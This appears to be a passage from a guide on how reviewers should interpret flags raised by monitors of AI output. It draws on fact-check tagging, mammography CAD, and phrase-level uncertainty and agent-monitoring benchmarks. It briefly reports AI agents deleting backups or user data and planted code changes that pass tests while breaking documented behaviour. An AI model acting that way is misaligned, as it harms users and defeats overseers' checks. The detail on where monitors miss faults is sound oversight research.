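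People also resist a warning more when they have a conflicting opinion of their own. A general message about misinformation gives readers no specific claim to dispute. But the lie-detector participants had just read the account the AI judged, and those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). Subject experts might therefore be quicker than novices to dismiss a flag on a sentence that looks right to them.

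Asking for a warning may make people more willing to follow it. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which some participants could choose whether to see a lie detector's verdict. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow its accusations than people who received it automatically. This may be because the people who asked already trusted such tools. Still, an editor who chooses to run a checker may take its results more seriously than one who finds an automatic warning on every third report.

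The two sets of findings are compatible. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, participants rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time without a warning and 16% of the time with the tag "Rated false" directly underneath. So people can react too weakly to a warning about a specific item while also becoming a little more suspicious of everything else. A coarse flag could easily have both effects, leaving an editor uneasy about the whole report but unconvinced that any particular sentence in it is wrong.

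### A procedure for a flagged report

A reviewer can guard against all three errors by making separate decisions about separate parts, in a fixed order:

1. Establish what kind of fault the flag alleges.
2. Locate the fault.
3. Ask whether its cause could have affected other parts.
4. Check those parts.
5. Keep, repair or discard each part.

The procedure as a whole is untested. The third step limits spillover, because it requires a reason for extending doubt from one claim to another. In the fourth, the reviewer keeps looking after finding the first fault. To locate a fault, the reviewer has to compare claims with their sources, which is a better basis for rejecting a flag than an impression that the output looks fine.

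In the blood-pressure example, the banner flags a possible factual error, so the editor needs to compare claims with sources and can leave the report's tone and balance for later. If the checking tool keeps a log, the editor should look there first, since it may list the claim that failed.

Suppose there is no log. The editor numbers the 20 claims, notes the source of each, and starts with the eight that contain figures, because figures are quick to check and can do harm if wrong. Claim 3 gives a dropout rate of "about 10%", where the trial paper has 9.6%. That is loose but not false, so the editor substitutes the exact figure. Claim 14 gives the main trial's enrollment as 4,100, but the paper has 1,400.

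The editor now looks for the cause. The AI system's working notes contain the correct number, so the system swapped the digits when it wrote the report. It could have miscopied other figures too, and the error could have made anything calculated from the enrollment wrong, so the editor checks the remaining figures. Claim 15 gives the share of patients who had side effects, and it is still right when recalculated with 1,400 patients. Claim 18 says the trial was larger than an earlier one with 900 patients, which is also still true.

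The slip is no reason to doubt the 12 claims without figures. The editor checks two of them anyway, on drug interactions and on who should avoid the drug, because an error there could hurt someone.

| Claims | What the editor found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Enrollment wrong; correct figure in the trial paper | Repair |
| 3 | Loosely rounded | Keep, with the exact figure |
| 2, 5, 8, 11, 15, 18 | Figures agree with their sources | Keep |
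| 7, 12 | Safety information agrees with its sources | Keep |
| The other ten | Not checked; no link to the slip | Keep, and record as unchecked |

If each of the ten unchecked claims still has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is. The editor can reduce this chance with little effort by running the checker again on the corrected report. If the banner returns, the editor needs to keep searching. If it doesn't, and the checker is as accurate as the imperfect monitor in the earlier example, the chance of a remaining error falls to about 12%. That figure assumes the checker's misses are random, so it doesn't cover kinds of error the checker never detects.

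If the error had a different cause, the editor would check different claims. If the wrong number came from an unreliable web page, the editor would check every claim taken from that page, including those without figures. The editor can keep claims that a better source confirms, with a new citation, and should cut claims that no other source supports. If the system had recorded a check it never made, the editor would have to compare all 20 claims with the original sources.

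If the editor checks all 20 claims and finds nothing wrong, the banner may be a false alarm, or the checker may have used a source the editor hasn't seen. The editor should ask whoever runs the checker what triggered the banner before approving the report. If nobody knows, the editor can approve the report based on the 20 checks and record the banner as a suspected false alarm, so that the people who maintain the checker can investigate.

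## Reviewing output that carries no flag

When a report reaches the editor with no banner, the checker may have read it and correctly found no fault, read it and missed a fault, or not read it at all, perhaps because the report was too long or the checker had not reached it yet. The editor's screen looks the same in all three cases. At the rates assumed earlier, 27% of unflagged reports contain at least one wrong claim, even when the checker reads every report.

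### How much silence should reassure

The reader in the Bayesian model by Pennycook and colleagues has to allow for all three possibilities. Let c be the chance that a checker examined an item, and e the chance that the checker gets an examined item wrong. A true item goes without a warning unless a checker examined it and made a mistake, so its chance of having no warning is 1 − ce. A false item goes without one unless a checker examined it and judged it correctly, so its chance is 1 − c(1 − e). By Bayes' rule, the absence of a warning multiplies the odds that the item is true by

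(1 − ce) / (1 − c(1 − e)).

This is greater than 1 whenever checkers examine some items and do better than guessing. Pennycook and colleagues call the resulting rise in belief the implied truth effect. The rise is a mistake only if the reader misjudges how much the checkers covered or how often they err.

Misjudging a checker's coverage can have serious consequences. Suppose 5% of the claims are wrong in a set of 1,000 reports with 20 claims each. A checker that marks individual claims examines only the eight in each report that contain figures, and it misjudges 5% of those. It leaves the following claims unmarked.

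| Why the claim has no mark | Claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and right | 7,220 | 0 |
| Checked, but the checker missed the error | 20 | 20 |
| Never checked | 12,000 | 600 |

About 3.2% of the unmarked claims are wrong. An editor who thought the checker had examined everything would expect only 0.3% to be wrong, underestimating the risk by a factor of about 12. A more accurate checker would barely help, because even a perfect one would remove only 20 of the 620 errors.

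### Experiments with headlines and images

Pennycook and colleagues tested whether people trust untagged items more when other items are tagged. In the summer of 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags. The other saw six of the 12 false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The tag reduced the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the group that saw tags, average ratings of untagged headlines were slightly higher than in the group that saw none, at 0.229 compared with 0.220 for false headlines and 0.542 compared with 0.530 for true ones.

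These changes are tiny, and the researchers suspect that many participants overlooked or didn't understand the tags. But the rise for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the fall for tagged ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The second experiment, in 2019, used a much more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants, who sometimes shared political content online, reported whether they would consider sharing each headline rather than whether they believed it. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on 12 of 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true ones.

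| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The share of participants who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

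Trusting the unstamped headlines more was partly reasonable. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The extra trust was harmful when it went to the other four, which were false. With both stamps in use, four of the unstamped headlines were true and four were false, so a missing stamp no longer indicated whether a headline was true.

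Pennycook and colleagues estimate that false headlines would, on average, gain credibility if fact-checkers tagged fewer than a third of them. They add that the effect may be weaker when people believe that most headlines go unchecked. If the same proportions hold elsewhere, warnings can do more harm than good when they reach too few false items.

A later experiment found no such effect. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. For some participants, comments from other users corrected four of the six false posts. Belief in the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 points on a four-point scale when the comments had no link to a fact-check and fell by 0.06 when they had one, but neither change was distinguishable from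 chance.

This is weak evidence against the implied truth effect, because the corrections lowered belief in the corrected posts by only 0.16 points at most. A third of that is about 0.05, which the experiment could easily have missed. People also have little reason to think that other Facebook users check every post, so the model would predict only a small effect when those users leave a post uncorrected. Readers probably expect more thorough coverage from an automatic checker built into a product.

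People can also take the absence of a warning about one problem as reassurance about another. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people that tested labels identifying AI-generated images. These labels don't show whether the claim beside an image is true. They reduced belief in false claims shown with AI-generated images, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images. Similarly, an editor whose checker looks only for invented citations may be too confident about the doses in an unflagged report.

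### Cancers that software leaves unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software looks for signs of disease in medical images. In mammography, it usually marks suspicious areas for a radiologist to examine. Reviewers of AI output are in a similar position, since they have to search for faults themselves, using a machine's marks as a guide.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared film readers who had the software's output with others who read the same mammograms without it. Readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The researchers deliberately chose many cases in which the software failed, so the result doesn't mean that CAD made screening worse overall.

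Some recent AI systems classify the whole examination instead of marking an area, so their warnings are coarse flags. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested this format on 152 people without medical training. Each person searched 300 mammograms, and the researchers had added a cancer to 30 of them. The software flagged 20 of the 30 images with a cancer and 90 of the 270 without one. Its message appeared beside the image and gave no location.

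In two of the four experiments, the software displayed a message only on images it flagged as suspicious. In the other two, it also displayed either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on all the remaining images. Overall, participants missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them. This difference was larger when the software explicitly cleared the unflagged images than when it displayed nothing on them. Participants missed the fewest cancers when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

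Patterson and Kunar had no group that worked without software, so their experiments can't establish how much of the gap came from flags helping people find cancers and how much came from people being less careful when no flag appeared. In the experiment that displayed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images and nothing on others, participants instead missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

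Only 10 of the 190 images the software didn't flag contained a cancer, or about 5%, compared with 10% of all the images. But those ten were a third of all the cancers. Likewise, nearly all the outputs that a monitor doesn't flag can be free of faults even when the monitor misses a large share of the faults.

Rare faults are also harder to find. Patterson and Kunar describe earlier experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. One proposed explanation is that people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before reporting anything. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises a related concern that when AI sorts examinations by expected risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call something abnormal. A queue of unflagged reports contains fewer faults than the full set, so reviewers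 may miss more of those that remain, even if they don't trust the monitor.

One partial defence is to search before looking at the flags. Radiologists usually read a mammogram without CAD, then switch the marks on and look again, and Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory evidence that this finds more cancers than showing the marks from the start. Letting people choose whether to use the marks works less well. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people for whom the marks appeared automatically missed 26% of cancers, while people who could choose missed 32% but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Both groups missed a high proportion of cancers when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing.

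### Plain text beside highlighted text

Flags that mark specific claims create this problem within a single output, because highlighting claim 14 of 20 can make the other 19 look approved.

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented SpanUQ, their phrase-by-phrase measure of uncertainty. They warned that a user who sees some phrases highlighted may reasonably infer that the rest has been checked, when it has not. They advised designers to avoid displays that imply verification. They did not test this warning with readers, but the headline and mammogram experiments make it plausible.

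In a test of SpanUQ, human annotators judged 18.6% of the phrases in a sample of answers to be wrong. After the researchers set aside the 20% of phrases that SpanUQ rated most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. A display that highlighted only that 20% would leave about 45% of the errors unhighlighted. Answers averaged about 16 phrases, so a typical one would have roughly 13 unhighlighted phrases, at least one of them wrong. The model that wrote the answers was small, and a stronger model should make fewer errors.

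The model makes some of the remaining errors confidently. SpanUQ was trained on scores based on how often 20 other answers by the same model contradicted a phrase. If the model repeats a mistake in every answer, nothing contradicts it and the phrase gets a low uncertainty score. Annotators found that 8.6% of low-scoring phrases were wrong. Asking the same model again would not expose many of these errors, so a reader has to compare the unflagged text with outside sources.

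### Telling the reviewer what was checked

A scope statement is a line beside a flag, listing which parts the checker examined and for what. For the blood-pressure report, it might read, "Checked: eight claims with figures, against the cited papers. Not checked: the other 12 claims, balance and tone." A report with no flag needs this line just as much. The editor can then see that the lack of a mark on a claim about drug interactions is not evidence that the claim is right.

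People may ignore such statements, however. In the second headline experiment, the researchers explained at the start that nobody had checked some of the unlabelled headlines. Even so, more than a third of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps thought unlabelled headlines had been verified. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people about the drawbacks of CAD before they searched mammograms. A mild message had no effect, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance. A scope statement therefore probably needs to be blunt and close to the unchecked material. A general disclaimer that the checker can make mistakes is unlikely to be enough.

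Positive marks identify parts that passed a check. In the example with 20,000 claims, 7,240 would get a "passed" mark, and 0.3% of those are wrong. The 12,000 claims with no mark would be wrong 5% of the time, the same rate as with no checker. The editor could then spend time on the unmarked claims, which contain nearly all the errors.

"TRUE" stamps solved the problem in the headline experiment, whereas "Cancer Absent" messages seem to have made people miss more cancers. The marks probably had different effects because they added different information. The stamps separated checked headlines from unchecked ones, and the researchers made sure that every stamp was correct. The CAD software had examined every image, so a "Cancer Absent" message added no information about which images had been checked. It only made the software's conclusion more forceful, including on the ten images where the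 software had missed a cancer. Positive marks can show what a checker covered without showing which of its approvals are mistaken.

The value of a "passed" mark therefore depends on how reliably the checker catches wrong claims. If the checker in the example caught only 60% of the wrong claims it examined, 2.2% of the claims marked "passed" would be wrong, about eight times as many as before, but the mark would look the same. An organisation that uses such marks should measure how often marked claims are wrong and give reviewers that figure.

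Even experts may defer to an explicit verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. The experiment also tested wrong ratings in general, not only false reassurance. It still gives a designer reason to write "enrollment matches the trial paper" instead of "verified", because the narrower wording gives a reviewer less to over-trust.

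Positive marks also make unmarked material look worse. In the headline experiment, willingness to share true headlines without a stamp fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other headlines had "TRUE" stamps. The same effect would be a problem in AI review if reviewers deleted sound claims just because nobody had checked them.

Designers can also put a **separate mark on unchecked parts**, such as a grey label reading "not checked". If every part is labelled flagged, passed or not checked, the reviewer never has to interpret a blank. A label such as "check pending" would also warn readers when a check is delayed. According to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite, in 2017 Facebook took more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. In the example, though, 12 of every 20 claims would have a grey label, and reviewers might soon stop noticing them. It may be simpler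 to label whole sections, or to show the labels only when a reviewer is about to approve the report.

All of these marks depend on the checker's accuracy, which an organisation can test by picking unflagged reports at random and comparing every claim with its source. If the checker marks individual claims, the audit should cover the unmarked claims in a random set of reports. With the 40% coverage in the example, ten reports would contain about six wrong claims without a mark, compared with fewer than one if the checker had examined everything. A small audit could therefore reveal a serious misunderstanding about coverage, though measuring a low error rate precisely takes a much larger sample.

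Reviewers have to choose unflagged reports at random, because picking the ones that look suspicious will distort their estimate. They also need to check the reports against original sources, since running the same checker again could repeat its mistakes. A random check gives an average for all unflagged material, so it can't show that a particular report is correct. If a wrong dose could hurt someone, the editor should look up the dose even if it wasn't flagged.

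## Choosing the unit: whole output, step, claim or phrase

A flag on claim 14 saves the editor from searching for the wrong trial size, as they would have to with a banner over all 20 claims, but it helps only if the monitor points to the right claim and the editor uses the location well. Monitors often find roughly the right place in a short text, but do worse as agent transcripts get longer. Few experiments have tested how people use a location, and the results depend heavily on the task.

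### How monitors score words, answers and phrases

Many located flags start from a measure of the AI model's own uncertainty. The measure that takes the least computation uses the probability the model gave each word. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates, and a word with a low probability gets a high uncertainty score. The score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to truth. In the sentence about Marie Curie quoted earlier, the word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate score because the sentence could easily have continued in other ways.

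A program can measure confidence in a whole answer by prompting the model to give a confidence percentage, or by having it answer the same question many times and measuring how much the answers disagree. Repeated answering is more informative, but it takes 10 to 20 times as much computing and still produces a single number for the whole answer. If the answer contains a chain of reasoning, the program can prompt the model for a confidence figure at every step.

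SpanUQ, the phrase-by-phrase method that Zhang and colleagues developed, aims to capture what repeated answers reveal without paying for them each time. They built its training data in four stages:

1. The model answers a question once, then 20 more times with more randomness.
2. A second model splits the first answer into claims and records where each one begins and ends.
3. For each claim, the second model notes whether each of the other 20 answers supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
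4. The claim's uncertainty is the number of contradictions divided by the number of contradictions and supports together.

If 12 of the 20 answers support a date, four contradict it and four leave it out, the date's uncertainty is 4/(12 + 4), or 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these figures from the main model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it writes. The network has 32 slots, each of which can output one phrase's start and end, the probability that the phrase is a real claim, and its uncertainty. The network scores every phrase in a single pass and adds less than 3% to the main model's running time. Each model needs its own network, and the method requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who can reach a model only over the internet can't use it.

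SpanUQ scored 0.939 at telling uncertain phrases from certain ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Word probabilities, combined over each phrase, scored 0.603. The best method based on repeated answers scored 0.808, limited by having to give every phrase in an answer the same score. "Uncertain" here means that the model's answers contradict one another, so an uncertain phrase can still be true. Of the phrases labelled highly uncertain, 22.3% were factually correct and would be false alarms if a display flagged them all.

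SpanUQ also has to work out where each claim begins and ends. It scored 0.910 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that match real claims with the share of real claims found. The matching rule was lenient, requiring only that the words shared by the proposed and real phrases make up at least 30% of all the words the two covered. Splitting answers into sentences scored 0.613, probably because a sentence often contains several claims. These scores measure how well each method finds claims of any kind, correct or faulty, and finding the faulty ones is harder.

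### How accurately monitors locate faults

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked the false or unsupported words in AI-written answers, summaries, biographies and translations. Some of its 6,461 texts were written by models several years old. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, gave the most consistent results across tasks of the detectors tested. It was instructed to reason about each text and pick out unsupported passages, and its highlights overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, or 74.9%.

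The boundaries were often wrong. In texts that averaged 97 words, highlights that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short missed 31. In the blood-pressure report, 23 extra words might cover the claims on either side of the trial's enrollment. The editor would still find the wrong number, but would also have to check two sound claims.

The detector was better at finding faulty sentences (F1 of 0.691) than faulty words (F1 of 0.498), partly because a sentence is a bigger target. Flagging the sentence is precise enough for many reviewers, since an editor who knows which sentence is wrong has only a few words to compare with the source.

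Huang and Lane had another model, GPT-5.4, classify the 2,524 spans that the detector missed. It attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human labellers. If those classifications and the other labels are correct, the detector overlapped about 89% of the real faults. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications by hand, so 89% is probably an upper estimate.

A detector can also meet an overlap standard by highlighting too much, since highlighting the entire text would overlap every marked span. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific papers, therefore limits both the number and length of the excerpts a model may return. An organisation that measures its own located flags needs a similar limit, or it will reward the monitor for returning to coarse flags.

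Accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. One of the trained detectors that Huang and Lane tested scored 0.865 on questions from the dataset it had trained on, but 0.327 and 0.435 on two other sets of questions. Skill at solving problems also doesn't guarantee skill at locating errors, according to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025). The paper reported low scores at pinpointing mistakes in students' solutions, even when the models were given the correct solution. Those models are now out of date, but the paper's conclusion is a good reason to measure the two skills separately.

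Agent transcripts are a harder case. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, a set of tests for monitors of coding agents. One test uses 100 real sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and name the messages or tool results that reveal it. In one example, the agent's cleanup routine risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

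The best of the eight models tested named at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions when a program had sorted the record into linked groups of requests, actions and responses. The best figure with the raw record was 55%. Averaged over three models reading the raw record, the figure fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. A session counted as a success even if the reviewer would have needed more than the one correct piece to understand the problem.

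Monitors can also find the right place but misunderstand what is wrong there. In another part of AgentMonBench, the researchers planted five changes in each piece of software that contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. One change loosened a scoring rule that had required an exact match. Sorting the code in a similar way raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for identifying the changed code from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for explaining what the change did stayed at 0.60. If a flag points to the right line but describes the wrong fault, a reviewer who looks only for that fault may dismiss the flag.

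### When the human labels are wrong

Organisations usually test flags that locate a fault by comparing them with faults people have marked, and those marks can be unreliable. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to highlight errors in short AI-written texts advertising hotels. Experts examined 60 of the highlighted passages and found no error in 32 of them. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, although passing earned them a bonus. When two sets of workers marked the same texts, the F1 for overlap between their highlights was only about 0.3.

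Over-marking was more common when the source text was long. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in the source marked it as an error. Reviewers of AI reports might do the same under time pressure, so separate marks for "the source contradicts this" and "I couldn't find this in the source" could help.

Specialists would presumably do better than crowdworkers, but they will still disagree about some faults. The UK AI Security Institute notes that one annotator may be enough for an objective question, such as whether an agent produced valid code, but a question such as whether an output was harmful may need several. When a monitor's result differs from a human's mark, a second person should check the passage before the organisation counts the difference as the monitor's mistake.

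### How small units multiply false alarms

A monitor that flags steps makes many more decisions than one that flags transcripts, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another. A clean transcript of 100 steps then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting no flags, so 63% of such transcripts get at least one. Under the same assumptions, a monitor that judged each word separately would flag at least one word in 99% of clean 500-word reports. To flag only 5% of clean 100-step transcripts, the step monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 2,000.

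In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because an unusual project may set off the monitor repeatedly. Fewer clean transcripts would then get a flag, but those that did would get more flags each.

When harmful steps are rare, most step-level flags will be wrong. If 0.1% of steps are harmful, as in the earlier example, 1,000 transcripts of 100 steps will include 100 harmful steps among 100,000. If the monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, only 8% of its flags are correct.

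The reviewers may still have less to read than with coarse flags. Suppose they judge each flagged step by reading it and the four steps around it. The step monitor's 1,089 flags would then require reading about 5,400 steps. Suppose another monitor flags whole transcripts, catching 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 131 transcripts, and 65% of its flags would be correct, but reviewers would have to read 13,100 steps to cover those transcripts in full. A false alarm takes much less reading to dismiss when it points to a step than when it covers a whole transcript. The danger with the step monitor is alarm fatigue, because it raises 11 false alarms for every real fault.

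### Faults that no single part contains

Some faults, such as the deletion of the backups at step 63, are visible only to someone who reads several parts together. In Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov (2026), *Control OSWorld*, a monitor that scored full transcripts caught more bad runs at low false-alarm rates than one that scored each step as it occurred.

Some faults in a report don't lie in any single claim. If the trial's length is 12 months in claim 6 and 18 months in claim 16, checking each claim separately won't reveal the conflict. Comparing them shows that one is wrong, but the report alone doesn't show which, so a checker should flag the pair. Omissions are even harder to locate. A report could describe six favourable trials accurately and leave out two unfavourable ones. Every claim would pass, and no highlight could mark the omission because the report has no text about the missing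 trials.

A monitor can read the whole transcript, decide once whether to flag it, and then list the steps that led to the decision. Because it makes only one decision per transcript, false alarms don't accumulate across steps, and the reviewer still has a place to start.

But a flag raised after the last step comes too late to save the backups. Agents that can do lasting damage also need a check before each risky action, and checking only those actions keeps false alarms manageable. If only five of the 100 steps delete files, send messages or spend money, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of such steps will interrupt about 5% of clean sessions instead of 63%.

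### What reviewers gain from a location

No published experiment seems to have given people correct safety flags on AI output and varied only how precisely the flags located the fault. The nearest equivalent is an airport security study, *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018), in which 140 people looked for prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin bags. Some had no help, some saw a cue that the bag contained a prohibited item, some saw a cue that pointed to the item, and others could switch between these options.

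People who saw cues that marked a location detected prohibited items better and responded faster. Letting people choose the type of cue brought no benefit. The researchers also varied how reliable the cues were, so some warnings were wrong. The result is good evidence that location helps in a visual search.

When a bag contains a weapon, a located cue can still put its red frame around something else, a failure that isn't possible with a whole-bag cue. A later experiment, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), included these "miscues". Participants with the aid chose their own type of cue, so the experiment doesn't show which type was better. Novices detected more with the aid than without it, but certified screeners did not.

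Highlighting a possible fault spares the reviewer the search, but they still have to check it, so a highlight should help most when the reviewer can recognise a fault on sight. Airport screeners often can, because they can see whether the red frame contains a gun. Most review of AI output takes more checking. For example, an editor has to open the trial paper to find out whether a highlighted "4,100" is correct.

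In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), Vasconcelos and colleagues compared three ways of showing AI code completions to 30 programmers. Highlighting the words that programmers were predicted to be most likely to change led to faster work and more targeted edits than showing plain code. Highlighting the words that the model had considered least probable brought no benefit. Both methods highlighted individual words, so the difference came from how well the highlights matched what programmers needed to fix. The completions were far shorter than what coding agents now write, and the experiment provides little evidence about finding one bad decision in a long session.

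Later work on translation found that even well-founded highlights may not save time. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. A quarter saw no highlights. The rest saw highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or changes that at least two of three earlier translators had made.

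None of the three kinds of highlight made translators consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared the same translators' speed with and without highlights. With them, two-thirds of the translators took up to twice as long on biomedical texts, but two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Editing also took longer when highlights covered more of the text. Highlights may have saved so little time because translators have to read every sentence anyway. Only six translators used each kind of highlight, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

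### Uncertainty shown for the answer, the step or the word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared different units in the same task. The 192 participants were Americans who had used AI chatbots and did not work in medicine, and nearly all had a degree. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers prepared in advance, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, they could open links in the AI's answer or search the web.

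The four groups, each of 48 people, saw the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty scores. A second saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer. A third saw the answer's reasoning as a diagram, with separate scores for a central claim and each argument for or against it. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading for greater uncertainty, and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before the display emphasised it.

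| | No scores | Whole answer | Reasoning step | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No clear change | **31.8%** | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | **24.7%** | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

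Bold figures differ from the group without scores by more than chance would readily explain.

Word-level scores made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. People who saw the scores agreed with 88.6% of correct answers, compared with 82.7% in the group without scores, and with 57.3% of wrong answers, compared with 51.7%. The extra right answers and the extra wrong ones roughly cancelled out, so accuracy barely changed. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, as readers may do with any unflagged text. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

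People shown step-level scores checked outside sources less, and 74.3% of their responses listed the AI's answer as a basis for the decision, compared with 67.5% in the group without scores. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. If so, the substitution didn't reduce their accuracy, but outside checking may not have helped much with questions this hard; one participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got half the questions right.

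The size of the fall in link clicking is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the step-level group, the reported click rate was 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The overall rate should lie between those two figures, but the paper reports 31.8%. Web searches also fell, and the participants' own reports are consistent with less clicking, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The rise in agreement with word-level scores is modest and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

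The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about safety flags. First, participants saw a model's uncertainty scores, which can be low for a wrong answer, and never saw a warning that someone had confirmed. Second, the scoring method and the display changed along with the unit. The whole-answer score was the model's self-reported confidence, while the word scores came from token probabilities. A bar, a diagram and red shading could also affect people differently even if they carried the same information. For example, the diagram may have discouraged people from clicking links because it looked thorough, regardless of its unit.

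None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, so a designer shouldn't assume that more detail will make reviewers more careful. A team that adds step-level scores to a review screen should at least measure whether reviewers still open the sources. The results could be quite different if an editor who knows the subject and has the trial paper at hand sees a correct flag on one claim.

### Matching the unit to the fault

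A monitor doesn't have to locate a harmful step very accurately to save reviewers time. Suppose it correctly flags a transcript in which one of 100 steps is harmful. An engineer who checks the steps in random order needs to check 50.5 on average to find the harmful one. If the monitor also names a step and is right 60% of the time, an engineer who starts there and keeps searching if that step is harmless needs to check about 21 on average. But an engineer who checks only the named step and closes the case if it is harmless will dismiss 40% of correct flags. The named step should therefore be where the reviewer starts, and the warning should still cover the whole transcript.

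The unit should be large enough to contain the whole fault and small enough for the reviewer to act on separately. If the monitor can't locate faults that precisely, flagging a larger unit avoids implying that it can. For example, an accurate flag on a paragraph is more useful to an editor than a highlight on the wrong number.

| Unit | Faults it suits | How accurately monitors locate them | Decisions it supports |
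|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | Wrong subject, one-sided selection, missing material, a breach that disqualifies the work | No location needed | Discard, escalate or check everything |
| Linked steps or claims | Contradictions, actions that are harmful only in context | At best, one correct piece of evidence in 61% of coding sessions (Sun and colleagues) | Investigate the connection, then repair the parts it affects |
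| Single step | Deleting files, sending messages or spending money without permission | Depends on how much context the monitor reads; false alarms add up in long transcripts | Block, approve or undo the action |
| Claim or sentence | False or unsupported statements | F1 of 0.691 for sentences (Huang and Lane) | Check, correct or cut the claim |
| Phrase or word | Wrong numbers, names, dates or doses | F1 of 0.498 for exact words (Huang and Lane) | Correct the detail, with the source at hand |

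## Deciding how many flags to raise

Flagging whole transcripts avoids the false alarms that build up over many steps, but most flags will still be wrong if faults are rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day, and 10 of them contain a harmful action. A monitor flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the good ones. It raises nine correct flags and about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

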